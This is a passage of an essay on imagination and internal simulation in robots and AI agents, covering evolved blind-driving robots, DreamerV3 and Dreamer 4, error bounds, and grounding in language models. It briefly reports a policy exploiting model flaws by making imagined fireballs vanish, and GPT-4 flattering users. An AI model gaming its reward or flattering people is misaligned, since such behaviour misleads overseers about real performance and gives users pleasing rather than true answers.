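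The researchers wanted to know whether these codes could come to represent places more objectively. By their definition, a system represents a place systematically if it uses a certain code, or one that works in much the same way, whenever it is at that place and never elsewhere. The network usually gave a place a different code on each visit. But where a route crossed itself, it often developed codes for the two visits that worked in the same way. It could then apply what it had learned to expect after the first visit to the second, and correctly predict the results of a path it had never taken, which it could not have done from a memorised list of moves and sensations.

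Chrisley and Holland use a prank to illustrate why such codes matter. While a visitor to a conference in Skövde, Sweden, is out of the lecture theatre, the audience redecorates it to look just like one the visitor knows in Brighton. The visitor would be puzzled on returning but wouldn't conclude that they were in Brighton, because they know where they are partly from how they got there. A location code that depends on the moves so far gives the agent a simple version of this knowledge, and such a code is easier to see as being about a place than about a pattern of four bits. But it is never completely reliable, because small differences between codes can grow as the network applies T repeatedly.

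### Driving blind

Chrisley's agent predicted a grid but did not have to use its predictions to drive anywhere. People can do something like navigating by prediction. In experiments by Lee and Thompson, people looked around a room, closed their eyes, and then walked to marks on the floor, avoided obstacles and threw things at targets almost as accurately as when they could see. In *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001) tried to give a robot the same ability. They simulated a Khepera, a small round robot with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. It is about 55 millimetres across, and its sensors have about the same range.

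An evolutionary algorithm trained the robots' networks by scoring many of them, keeping the best and copying those with random changes. It ran for 500 generations of 150 networks each. In one experiment, the score depended only on driving fast and straight without hitting anything, and the robots soon managed this. In the next, the algorithm picked the 60 best drivers in each generation, then the 30 of these that best predicted their own next sensor readings.

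For the blind test, the researchers chose the 20 best predictors from each of two small mazes. Each robot first drove for 200 or 250 time steps with its sensors on. It then alternated between ten blind steps, with its own predictions as its only input, and 40 steps with its sensors on, until it had done five blind stretches. The two robots the paper describes in detail collided only once between them, but they came close to the walls and usually failed to start a turn when they needed to.

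The networks had learned to predict the side sensors, which are active for long periods when a robot follows a corridor, but not the front sensors. Because their range is so short, the front sensors respond only when the robot has almost reached a wall. If a front sensor changed in one step out of twenty, a network that always predicted no change would be right 95 per cent of the time but would never predict a wall. Average accuracy was therefore a poor measure of whether the predictions were good enough to steer the robot.

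Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, dropped accuracy from the score altogether. They also gave the simulated robot a different sensor, with ten inputs and a range of about 30 centimetres, and a simpler world of four equal corridors arranged in a square. The sensor could see four rods, one beyond the end of each corridor, but not the walls. They first evolved a module that turned sensor readings into wheel speeds, using the score

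f = v_l + v_r − |v_l − v_r|,

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels, from 0 for full speed backwards to 1 for full speed forwards. This always equals twice the speed of the slower wheel, so a robot gets a high score only if both wheels go forwards fast. Then they evolved a separate prediction module, which supplied the driving module's input when the robot was blind. It earned its score in the same way, according to how well the robot drove on its predictions.

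This worked much better. One robot drove a whole blind lap of more than 100 steps, including four well-timed turns, and its path was almost the same as when it could see. Some robots continued for hundreds of steps. Many other attempts ended in a collision, but often after a fairly small mistake. In one, the robot turned too early and would have hit a wall. When the researchers repeated the run without walls, the robot's path still had nearly the right shape, but at the wrong angle. Success also depended on how the robot had learned to drive. Some driving modules headed straight for a rod and then turned sharply, and the researchers never found a prediction module that worked with these.

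The successful robot's self-generated input looked quite unlike the real sensor readings, so the robot was not predicting its sensations in any ordinary sense. The same was true of every other prediction module examined. With the sensors on, one hidden unit, h2, controlled the turns. It became inactive when the rod went out of view, and the robot then turned right for five steps. With the sensors off, h2 stayed fully active. Two other units, h1 and h3, slowed the right wheel instead, and the turn took four steps.

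Part of the reason is that a blind robot, unlike a sighted one, has to keep track of how much of a turn it has completed. For several steps of each turn no rod is in view, and the real readings stay the same until the next rod appears. The driving module has no memory, so a faithful copy of those readings would give the robot no way to track its progress. The self-generated readings kept changing through this period, and four of the ten seem to have acted as a counter.

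Ziemke and colleagues ask whether this counts as a simulation of perception, and suggest that the hidden units may be a better place to look for the robot's equivalent of a perception. Activity in h1 and h3 was at least roughly similar in the two conditions. For the informational account, it matters whether seeing and imagining share structures. The blind robot used the same driving module but relied on different parts of it, so it is doubtful that its states meant "rod ahead".

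Shea's theory gives a more favourable result. The self-generated readings corresponded to stages of the robot's journey, the robot used this correspondence to time its turns, and the evolutionary algorithm preserved the module because it worked. The readings could therefore be about how far the robot had gone. The scoring also weakens the worry that a network trained to predict readings can only represent readings, because the algorithm scored this module on whether the robot could keep driving and never compared its output with a real reading. But the four corridors were alike, so the sequence of readings could start again after every turn, and the robot needed no state indicating which corridor it was in.

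### Two rooms and three concepts

Someone who imagines walking through a building probably thinks of a corridor and then a corner, rather than predicting each tenth of a second. Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke designed a model that imagines at this coarser level. They put a simulated Khepera robot in an environment with two rooms of different sizes, joined by a short corridor. A separate controller kept the robot following the wall on its right.

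The model has two levels. The lower one sorts the robot's sensor and motor values into categories, which the researchers call concepts. Nobody labels the categories in advance. The method detects changes in the flow of values and can add categories as needed. With some settings it produced three concepts: following a wall, turning left at a corner, and driving straight ahead in the corridor. With others it produced five, adding one for right turns and another for right turns in the corridor. The upper level is a recurrent network that predicts the next concept and how many seconds it will last.

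With three concepts, a lap of both rooms has 16 transitions. Networks trained by backpropagation predicted at most 15 of them correctly, while an evolutionary algorithm produced a network that predicted all 16. With five concepts, a lap has 20 transitions, and the best network predicted 18. It missed the two corridor concepts, which each occur only once per lap.

These scores are less impressive than they sound. In the version with three concepts, every second segment is a wall, and the segments between walls are all corners except for two passages through the corridor. A rule that always predicts a corner after a wall, and a wall after anything else, would get 14 out of 16 right. The real test is predicting the two corridor passages. The evolved network passed it with three concepts, but the best network with five concepts failed it.

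The researchers then changed the rooms and let the trained robot drive through 10,000 transitions without further learning. When they added a round object, the network got about 15 per cent of the concepts wrong. When they closed the corridor, it got practically all of them wrong. But when they made the small room longer, it still got more than 99 per cent right, as it had in the original rooms, and predicted the durations about as well as before. When they picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere on its usual path, it made one or two wrong predictions and then recovered.

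In the imagination test, the robot drove through ten transitions and stopped. The upper network then used its own predictions as input for the rest of that lap and all of the next. It produced the right concept all 22 times. The durations were roughly right for corners, too short for the corridor and often very inaccurate for walls.

The published durations suggest a less favourable reading, which the paper does not discuss. The table shows them in seconds as the robot moves from the corridor into the large room and, half a lap later, from the corridor into the small one. I left out the corners, which all last about 0.6 seconds.

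| Segment | Large room, real | Large room, imagined | Small room, real | Small room, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor into the room | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| First wall | 6.7 | 8.92 | 3.4 | 8.92 |
| Second wall | 6.0 | 6.28 | 2.5 | 6.28 |
| Third wall | 6.1 | 3.86 | 2.6 | 3.86 |
| Fourth wall | 6.5 | 1.23 | 2.7 | 1.23 |

Both rooms produce the same sequence of concepts, so the sequence repeats every eight segments and only the durations distinguish the rooms. The imagined durations also repeat every eight segments, to within a ten-thousandth of a second. The robot therefore imagines going round the same room again and again, and it can get every concept right even though it no longer distinguishes the two rooms.

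The network did keep some trace of the difference while the robot was driving. When it received real durations at every step, it predicted 3.6 seconds for the third wall of the large room and 2.5 for the third wall of the small one. When it received only its own output, the difference disappeared. This may also be why lengthening the small room changed its predictions so little.

Each imagined wall is about two and a half seconds shorter than the last, until the corridor comes round again. Each predicted duration is fed back in as input, so the network may be using the durations to count the walls it has passed since the corridor. If so, they help it predict when the corridor will return but carry little information about the length of the walls. Similarly, the blind robot's self-generated readings helped it time a turn without resembling what it would have seen.

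Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke acknowledge that their simulation is not accurate enough for a blindfolded robot to navigate by. At the first wall of the small room, a robot that relied on the imagined duration would keep driving for more than five seconds after it should have turned. They also point out that prediction and imagination have no influence on the robot's behaviour in this model. By the standard of Shea's theory, this is a serious shortcoming, because the three concepts match the rooms in some respects but the robot never uses the match.

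### Turning concepts back into sensations

We can't learn much from a list of concepts and durations about how the rooms would appear to the robot, so the researchers used inversion, a technique that turns each concept back into typical sensor and motor values. They could then draw the path the robot would have taken from the motor values, and the walls it would have detected along the way from the sensor values.

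Inversion can't recover everything, because each concept stands for a range of situations. With three concepts, the drawing looks very little like the rooms. There is no concept for a right turn, so the robot mostly classifies the turns on either side of the corridor as following a wall, and the drawing shows them that way. The robot starts and finishes its lap in the same corner of the large room, but in the drawing the two points are far apart. With five concepts, the drawing of what the robot perceived looks much more like the real rooms. The researchers did not draw what the robot imagined with five concepts, because its network could not predict the whole sequence.

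The researchers argue that the drawing of what the robot imagined should be compared primarily with a drawing of what it perceived while driving, using the same concepts for both, rather than with the real rooms. This is reasonable, because imagination can hardly be expected to include what perception left out. If a robot perceives a right turn as part of a wall, accurate imagination would do the same. The comparison also avoids judging the robot by a floor plan it does not have. The researchers find that the imagined drawing is much more similar to the perceived one than to the real rooms.

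The robot perceived very different durations in the large and small rooms, but its concepts for the two rooms are the same, so a drawing of an imagined lap should give both rooms walls of the same lengths. The robot's imagination lacks a difference that was available in its perception, which is a fault by the fairer measure as well.

### A robot's expectations as a description of experience

Inversion helps researchers describe a robot's own states. Chrisley and Joel Parthemore want to use a robot to describe visual experience in general, including that of animals and people. They start from the difficulty that experience seems to have non-conceptual content, meaning that it represents the world in a way that does not require concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* notes that philosophers have used the idea to explain the behaviour of creatures without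 language. If such a creature has states with content but no concepts, that content must be non-conceptual.

We usually state the content of a thought with a clause, such as "that there is a desk to the left". This may be misleading when we describe an infant or a robot that sees the desk but has no concept of desks or of left. Chrisley and Parthemore (2007), in *Robotic Specification of the Non-Conceptual Content of Visual Experience*, propose using images instead. An image can specify an experience by giving anyone who looks at it an experience with the same content. It can also refer to the content as a label would, if readers know how to interpret it.

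We experience more than the light reaching the eye at one moment, so an ordinary photograph would not be enough to depict an experience. Someone looking at a cat behind a picket fence sees strips of fur but has a sense of a whole cat. The philosopher Alva Noë calls the difficulty of explaining this the problem of perceptual presence. In Chrisley and Parthemore's solution, what the robot represents at some place in the scene depends on what it expects its camera to receive if it looks there. A program can combine these expectations into an image that includes parts of the scene the camera is not pointing at.

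In *Synthetic Phenomenology*, the robot models a hypothetical organism, and the images specify what that organism would experience. The method could also be useful when sensory input is temporarily absent. If someone caps the camera, the robot's learned expectations are still in its network, and a program could still assemble them into an image. But someone would have to decide which movements the image should cover. It seems right to include what the robot would see after moving its camera slightly. If the image also included everything it would see after driving down the corridor and through the next door, it would no longer show what the robot sees now.

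### Can there be perception without interaction?

Expectations about the results of movement are also central to the best-known objection to this approach. In 2001, Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued that seeing is something we do, not a picture or pattern in the head. A perceiver has a practical grasp of how sensory input changes with movement. For example, we feel that a sponge is soft by pressing it and finding that it gives way, and no single moment of pressure on the skin contains the softness. If perceiving is a skilled interaction with things, then a robot that stands still and replays a pattern of corridors and corners has none of what matters in perception, because it has nothing to interact with.

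Haikonen replies that imagining explores the same dependencies as perceiving. When we imagine pressing a sponge, we imagine it giving way, and when we imagine walking round a desk, its other side comes into view. What comes next in the replay depends on what we imagine doing. In *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior*, Markkula (2015) brings perception closer to imagining by treating perception itself as a kind of covert behaviour.

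Whether Haikonen's reply applies to a particular robot depends on how its loop works. It fits Chrisley's map well, since the network takes the move as a separate input. The agent can start from any location code and predict the result of each of its eight moves, including moves it has never made there. The model with two rooms has no such input. Its concepts combine sensor and motor values, so the network can only continue the usual tour along the right-hand wall and cannot imagine turning round. The blind robot of 2005 is an intermediate case. Its prediction module takes the wheel speeds as input, but these always come from the same driving module, so in practice the robot imagines only what it would do anyway.

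O'Regan and Noë could also answer that learned dependencies are not enough. A person who presses a real sponge finds out at once if it is hard, but an imagined sponge behaves only as the person expects. This can matter a lot, as it did for the robot that imagined two identical rooms, because nothing in its loop could have corrected the mistake. The difference suggests that imagining is less reliable than perceiving, and perhaps that it feels different. It doesn't follow that the imagined states are about nothing, since the robot's imagined small room can only be the wrong size if it is supposed to be the small room.

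## Agents that learn to act inside a learned model

The robot that imagined two identical rooms never used its predictions for anything. Many researchers now use a similar loop to teach agents skills. The agent practises on experience that a neural network generates, and the researchers then test it on the real task, usually a video game or a job for a robot arm.

These designs consist mainly of an encoder, a dynamics model and a policy. The encoder compresses each observation, such as a video frame, into a short code. The dynamics model takes the code and an action and predicts the next code, and often also the reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Together, the encoder and the dynamics model make up a world model. The policy chooses an action for each code. Researchers train it by letting it act inside the world model, in the same kind of loop that the imagining robots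 used, and making the actions that led to high predicted rewards more likely. A sequence of steps in this loop is called a rollout, and everything in it after the starting point is an offline state.

### Dodging imaginary fireballs

Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design with a world model and a controller in 1990. Ha and Schmidhuber were the first to make the method work at scale on raw pixels, in *World Models* (2018), according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). They let an agent act at random in a game for 10,000 rounds and recorded the frames and actions. An encoder learned to compress each frame into 32 or 64 numbers, depending on the game, and a recurrent network learned to predict the numbers for the next frame. The controller was deliberately simple, with about a thousand adjustable numbers compared with more than four million in the encoder. An evolutionary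 algorithm set the controller's numbers.

In a car-racing game that counts as solved at an average score of 900, a policy that received only the current code scored 632. A policy that also received the recurrent network's hidden state, which carries information about what is likely to come next, scored 906. This policy was trained in the real game, so the result shows only that the learned states were useful for driving.

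The other game was a scenario from VizDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom for AI research. Monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The recurrent network also learned to predict whether the player would die in the next frame, so the policy could train entirely inside the model. In the real game, the policy then survived about 1,100 time steps on average, where 750 counts as solving the task.

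Ha and Schmidhuber's first attempts had failed because the policy found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting, or that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. A model trained on random play is often wrong about situations that random play seldom reaches, and a search for high scores tends to find these mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber add that the policy had access to the model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game's memory.

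They reduced the problem by making the model less predictable. The recurrent network gives probabilities for many possible next codes, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice among them is. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested each policy 100 times in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
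| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random scored 210 in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so a policy trained in it could not learn to dodge. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the policy scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one.

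The 0.10 setting had the highest imagined score but the lowest score in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting because they could test in the real game. An agent cut off from the world could not run that test.

### The Dreamer agents

Danijar Hafner and others developed the method further in a series of agents called Dreamer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third, DreamerV3, in *Nature*. Its world model keeps a running memory h, which depends on the previous memory, code and action. At each step, the encoder uses h and the new video frame x to produce a code z, while another network tries to guess the code from h alone:

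with the frame: z(t) drawn from q(z | h(t), x(t))

without the frame: ẑ(t) drawn from p(z | h(t)).

Training pulls the guess towards the encoder's code. It also pulls the code towards the guess, but more weakly, which makes the codes easier to predict. The codes could become perfectly predictable by containing nothing about the frame. To prevent this, training stops pulling the two together once they are close enough, and it also teaches the model to reconstruct the frame from h and z. When there is no frame, the guess ẑ replaces z, and the policy uses it in the same way.

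The policy trains on imagined rollouts of 16 steps. This is too short to judge most plans, so a critic network estimates the rewards that would come later. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the estimated value of a point in the rollout as

R(t) = r(t) + γ[(1 − λ)v(t+1) + λR(t+1)],

where r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout instead of the critic. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. DreamerV3 uses 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5 per cent of its full value. If every step brought the same reward, the first 16 steps would make up only about 5 per cent of the discounted total. Much of what makes an imagined future look good or bad therefore comes from the critic's estimate.

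DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including how to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which it learned without human examples. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in an earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), that none of the other algorithms they compared found a diamond. DreamerV3 played the real game for about 1,400 hours in all and kept retraining its world model on the new frames, so fresh input could correct the model throughout.

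Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it only on 2,541 hours of contractors' gameplay, recorded with their mouse movements, key presses and achievements. The world model first learned to predict the recorded video. Then the policy learned to copy the players, and a reward predictor learned from the recorded achievements. Finally, the policy practised on rollouts that the world model generated from recorded scenes, while a penalty kept it close to the behaviour it had copied.

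The test consisted of 1,000 hour-long games in new, randomly generated worlds. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. Its imagined practice had made the agent faster and more successful, especially with the hardest items. During the test, the agent received live video, and a fixed series of prompts guided it from one item to the next.

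The model learned most of what it knew by watching video. With actions recorded for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it kept all of the benefit of the full record by one measure of image quality and 85 per cent by another. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game that it had seen only in videos without recorded actions.

### From games to robot arms

In 2026 several groups applied the method to physical robots. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes policies that train from scratch inside a world model, without imitating demonstrations, and then run on real robots. In one task, a robot arm must push a T-shaped block to the centre of a board and turn it to the correct orientation. The world model for this task was trained on four hours of data from a robot playing with the block.

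*WoVR* (2026) reports tests on two kinds of robot arm, with a separate world model for each and 30 real trials of every task. WMPO, a competing method that also trains policies in a world model, raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points on one arm but only 3.4 on the other, whose movements are noisier. The paper suggests that WMPO's policy had learned from the world model's hallucinations. It reports that its own method transferred well to both arms.

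A world model can also learn from the experience of other bodies. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes DreamDojo, which Nvidia trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people before training it on any robot. The videos contain no motor commands, so the model infers a substitute for them from how each scene changes. It then needs further training on a particular robot to learn what that robot's commands do.

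### How small errors grow

When the dynamics model runs on its own output, it makes a new error at every step and also carries the old ones forward. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a limit on the total, and several later papers use versions of it. Let d(k) be the distance between the imagined state and the real one after k steps, with the same actions in both. Suppose that each prediction adds an error of at most e, and that an existing error grows by a factor of at most L per step. Then

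d(k+1) ≤ e + L·d(k).

If the rollout starts from the correct state, d(0) = 0. After one step the error is at most e, after two steps at most e + Le, and after k steps at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying it by L and subtracting S cancels every term except the first and last, so (L − 1)S = L^k − 1. For L other than 1, the error is therefore at most

e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

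For L = 1, the error is at most ke. With e = 0.01 and k = 20, the upper bound is about 1.87 for L = 1.2, 0.2 for L = 1, and about 0.09 for L = 0.9. With the same e and L = 0.9, the error can never exceed 0.1, however long the rollout.

The size of L depends on what the agent is predicting. A pendulum with friction comes to rest in the same place after slightly different pushes, so a small error about the push dies away, and L is below 1. An error about where a desk stands stays the same size while the desk stays put, so L is 1. If a ball is about to hit the corner of the desk, a tiny error about its path can lead to a large error about which way it will bounce, so L is well above 1.

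The real error is often far below the limit. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a related limit for the difference between a policy's total reward in the model and in reality. It held in all 525 of their test cases, but in the median case it was 29 times too high in one set of tests and 286 times too high in the other. It also applies only if

γL(1 + P) < 1,

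where P measures how strongly the policy's actions change with the state. P matters because a policy that reacts to a wrong state may choose a different action, which takes it further from the real course of events. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, L(1 + P) would have to be below about 1.003, so the result doesn't cover tasks in which errors grow noticeably.

Timor and colleagues also consider errors in the predicted reward. Random errors average out over many rollouts, but a consistent bias does not. If the model always predicts a reward for a worthless move, more practice makes the policy more likely to choose it. Ha and Schmidhuber's policy had this problem with its vanishing fireballs. Training favours plans whose value the model overestimates, so the policy can go wrong even if the model's average error is small.

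### Keeping a rollout close to reality

One remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from recorded states. In the example with L = 1.2, a rollout of five steps has a limit of about 0.07, compared with 1.87 for 20 steps, so four short rollouts provide as many imagined steps as one long one with much less drift. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports that when language models simulated a web shop, plans made in the simulation worked about 70 per cent as often in the real shop, and nearly 100 per cent as often when the simulation began from real observations.

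Another remedy is to train the model to predict several steps ahead at once, so that it doesn't have to build on its own predictions. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) shows that for a horizon of H steps, this reduces one part of the limit on the error from H(H − 1)/2 units to H − 1, or from 190 to 19 when H is 20. The other part stays the same. In a simulated lunar landing, the multi-step model also made smaller errors.

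Dreamer 4's designers add a little noise to past frames as the model generates new ones, so small flaws in its output matter less. The model also predicts each clean frame directly, because they found the usual method left subtle errors that built up in long videos. With the other improvements all in place, this change reduced a measure of the difference between generated and real video from 124 to 57.

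As a policy trains, it also changes which situations the model has to predict, so a model that was good enough at the start may not be good enough later. World-VLA-Loop therefore retrains its model on rollouts of the updated policy, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). *Dream to Remember* (2026) used one of its two world models only to rehearse skills that the robot had learned in its real environment, because that model was judged too inaccurate to optimise a policy in.

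Learned models vary in how long they stay coherent. DreamerV3 could predict 45 frames of video from five frames and a list of actions. DreamDojo runs at ten frames per second and, according to The Decoder, stays stable for over a minute. Dreamer 4 can generate video indefinitely but draws on only the last 9.6 seconds, while earlier Minecraft models used 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. A human player tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside these Minecraft models. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in the best of the others, which tended to fill the scene with structures nobody had built.

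A rollout can be coherent but inaccurate, as the robot with two rooms showed. If a player in Dreamer 4's imagined world builds a wall, turns away for ten seconds and looks back, the model no longer has a record of the wall and can only generate something plausible.

### What a transferred skill shows about meaning

A high score inside the model is no evidence that the model's states are about anything. The policy that scored 2,086 in an imagined world without fireballs shows this. Success in the real game is much better evidence. The VizDoom policy never received a reward from the real game during training, so its ability to dodge real fireballs would be a strange coincidence if nothing in the imagined states had corresponded to them. Shea's theory requires a system to succeed by exploiting this kind of correspondence.

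A policy's success is evidence only about the features it relies on. Ha and Schmidhuber's model often got the number of monsters wrong, and the policy survived anyway. The policy may not even have relied on the positions of the fireballs. It scored 1,092 steps, far more than the 210 for random movement, but a fixed pattern of moving from side to side might also beat random movement. To test whether the policy responds to the fireballs, one could compare it with the best policy that ignores the screen, or alter the imagined fireballs and see whether it moves differently.

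The source of the skill also matters. Dreamer 4's policy began by copying skilled players, so its overall success is weak evidence about its imagined states. Its improvement after imagined practice is better evidence. The VizDoom model had learned only from random play, so its policy had no skilled behaviour to copy.

On the informational account, DreamerV3's imagined states are easier to count as meaningful than the blind robot's, because its perception and imagination share more. Training makes its guessed and perceived codes more similar, and the same policy responds to both. However, the Dreamer agents have live video when they are tested. So does the agent in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026), which practises the Atari game Boxing on imagined rollouts but receives a new observation before every decision in the test. These results show that an agent can learn offline,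 but unlike the blind robot, these agents did not have to act offline.

The states correspond to the game because of earlier input. Imagined practice adds no information about Minecraft to what the recordings contained, just as planning a route on a map adds no streets to it. The agent uses this practice to work out what to do in the world that the recordings describe. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes imagined practice as doing the planning in advance so that the agent can act quickly later. With a random reward predictor, the sealed network could also practise and might reach a very high score, but there would be no real task to which it could transfer what it learned.

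### When the world changes

Suppose the capped robot spends a night practising the route to its charger in a world model learned from its weeks of driving, and somebody moves a desk into its path. Every rollout then starts from a false belief about the layout. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) accounts for this by adding L^k·d(0) to the limit, where d(0) is the starting error and k is the number of steps. Over 20 steps, the starting error doesn't grow if L is 1, but it could grow to 38 times its size if L is 1.2.

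If somebody polishes the floor instead, so that the wheels slip, the starting state may be correct but the rules have changed. The figure for e no longer applies, because it came from comparing predictions with readings taken before the floor was polished. In both cases, no new readings contradict the robot's predictions, so it gets no sign that anything is wrong, and more practice only makes it better at driving through the office as it was before the change.

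The damage after the caps come off depends on how varied the robot's experience was. Dreamer 4 could handle the unfamiliar landscapes in its test because it had learned from recordings of many different worlds with the same rules. Similarly, a robot that had driven through many offices might steer round the desk as soon as it saw it, while one that had memorised a single route might not.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) gives some idea of how well performance holds up when conditions change, although its robot was not offline in between. The robot uses a learned world model to align a wrench with a nut. It trained in simulation with an object of one size and succeeded in 74 per cent of 31 real trials with that size. It was also tested on two sizes it had never trained on, and succeeded in 80 per cent of 15 trials with one and 33 per cent of 15 trials with the other. With so few trials, the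 true rate for the harder size could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 58 per cent. That size might also be difficult even for a robot that had trained on it.

An agent needs new input to adapt its policy to a changed world. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), DayDreamer, an earlier system for physical robots, keeps collecting experience with its latest policy and updating its world model. Dreamer 4 learns its world model from recordings and doesn't update it afterward. If a new version of Minecraft changed the recipe for a pickaxe, the agent would see on the screen that the old recipe had failed, but its model would still predict that the recipe would work.

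## Systems whose only input is text

Dreamer 4 learned about Minecraft from video, which shows what a player would see, but a language model trained only on text has never received a picture. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a vector, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Training adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more likely. Everything such a model could know about horses, colours or smells has to come from what people wrote about them. Researchers have studied these models more thoroughly than any other machines with little or no sensory input.

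Many current models also take images and sound, so a good answer from one of them about the colour of a lemon is little evidence of what a model can learn from text. The useful evidence comes from models trained on text alone, or from comparisons between these and models that have also learned from images. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* justifies such comparisons by arguing that there would be little reason to claim that grounding matters for a text-only system's concepts if they did not differ measurably from those of a grounded system.

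### An octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much text it receives. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is the communicative intent a person uses it to convey. Understanding e means working out i. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns a particular window, which is outside language. Training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn the pairs from it.

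Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, but when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send the sort of praise that B used to send. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller argue that the earlier replies seemed meaningful only because A supplied the meaning.

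The bear example has become weaker since 2020. Bender and Koller gave a version of A's question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced an irrelevant threat. Current models, including text-only ones, can produce sensible advice about bears, so GPT-2's failure is no longer good evidence for the argument. Their success doesn't show that the octopus would have coped, because they were trained on a huge amount of text that includes advice about bears, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting.

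Bender and Koller also say, correctly, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but this is a failure of recognition. Someone who has read about okapis without seeing a picture might fail to recognize one at the zoo, but can still use the word "okapi" to talk about okapis.

In a more controlled example, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what they do when they run. If a program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs, the code alone seems to leave the meaning out, though real code often includes tests that state the output a programmer expects from a given input. Ordinary text is also only form, but much of it reports events outside the text, including what happened when somebody did something.

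### How many words need direct grounding?

In *Language writ large*, a 2025 dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad applies his dictionary argument to language models. A word has direct grounding if a speaker can connect it to its referent through the senses and action. If a speaker learns a word like "zebra" from a description, the word has only indirect grounding, which Harnad calls parasitic on direct grounding.

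A speaker may need relatively few directly grounded words. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and others treated dictionaries as networks, with a link from each defining word to the word it defines. Someone who knows "female", "male" and "horse" can learn "mare" and "stallion" from definitions. But if a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", the reader has to learn one of them another way. The smallest set of words that could define all the others contained about 1 per cent of the dictionary's words, and every dictionary had a huge number of such sets.

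Harnad holds that a text-only model lacks even this 1 per cent, so it understands nothing. He admits that nobody knows how ChatGPT does so well without direct grounding, and suggests that regularities in language at very large scale help it.

The argument shows that definitions alone can't give a learner its first meanings. It also assumes that words can be connected to the world only through the learner's own senses. People who think there is meaning in language models reject this assumption, because the connection might come through the senses of the people who wrote the text.

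### Traces of the writers' senses

When people write that lemons are yellow, it is usually because somebody saw some lemons. The fruit affected a person's eyes, the person wrote a sentence, and the sentence changed a model's weights. People also write lies, jokes and novels, so this chain is too unreliable to meet Dretske's strict definition of information, though it could meet the weaker statistical versions.

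If a causal chain alone gave internal states their meaning, those states could never be mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to a model's training history, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer true answers, training preserves internal states partly because they help the model say true things about the world. A teleological theorist could then say that these states have the function of corresponding to the world, and that a false answer can result when they fail to perform it.

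This argument depends on what the graders reward. In the dialogue, Harnad complains that GPT-4 tends to flatter and agree with whoever is using it. If training rewarded a state because it helped please people, the state may be about what people like to hear. The argument is much stronger where graders check the facts.

Before any human feedback, a model's only task is to predict text, so its states might represent nothing beyond the text. The robot that only predicted its sensor readings raised the same problem. But a model can sometimes predict text better by keeping track of what the text describes. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its internal states contained the positions of the pieces. When they altered those states, the network's next moves changed to fit the altered board. *Meaning and understanding in large language models*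 (2023) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some models can achieve referential grounding in limited domains without human feedback.

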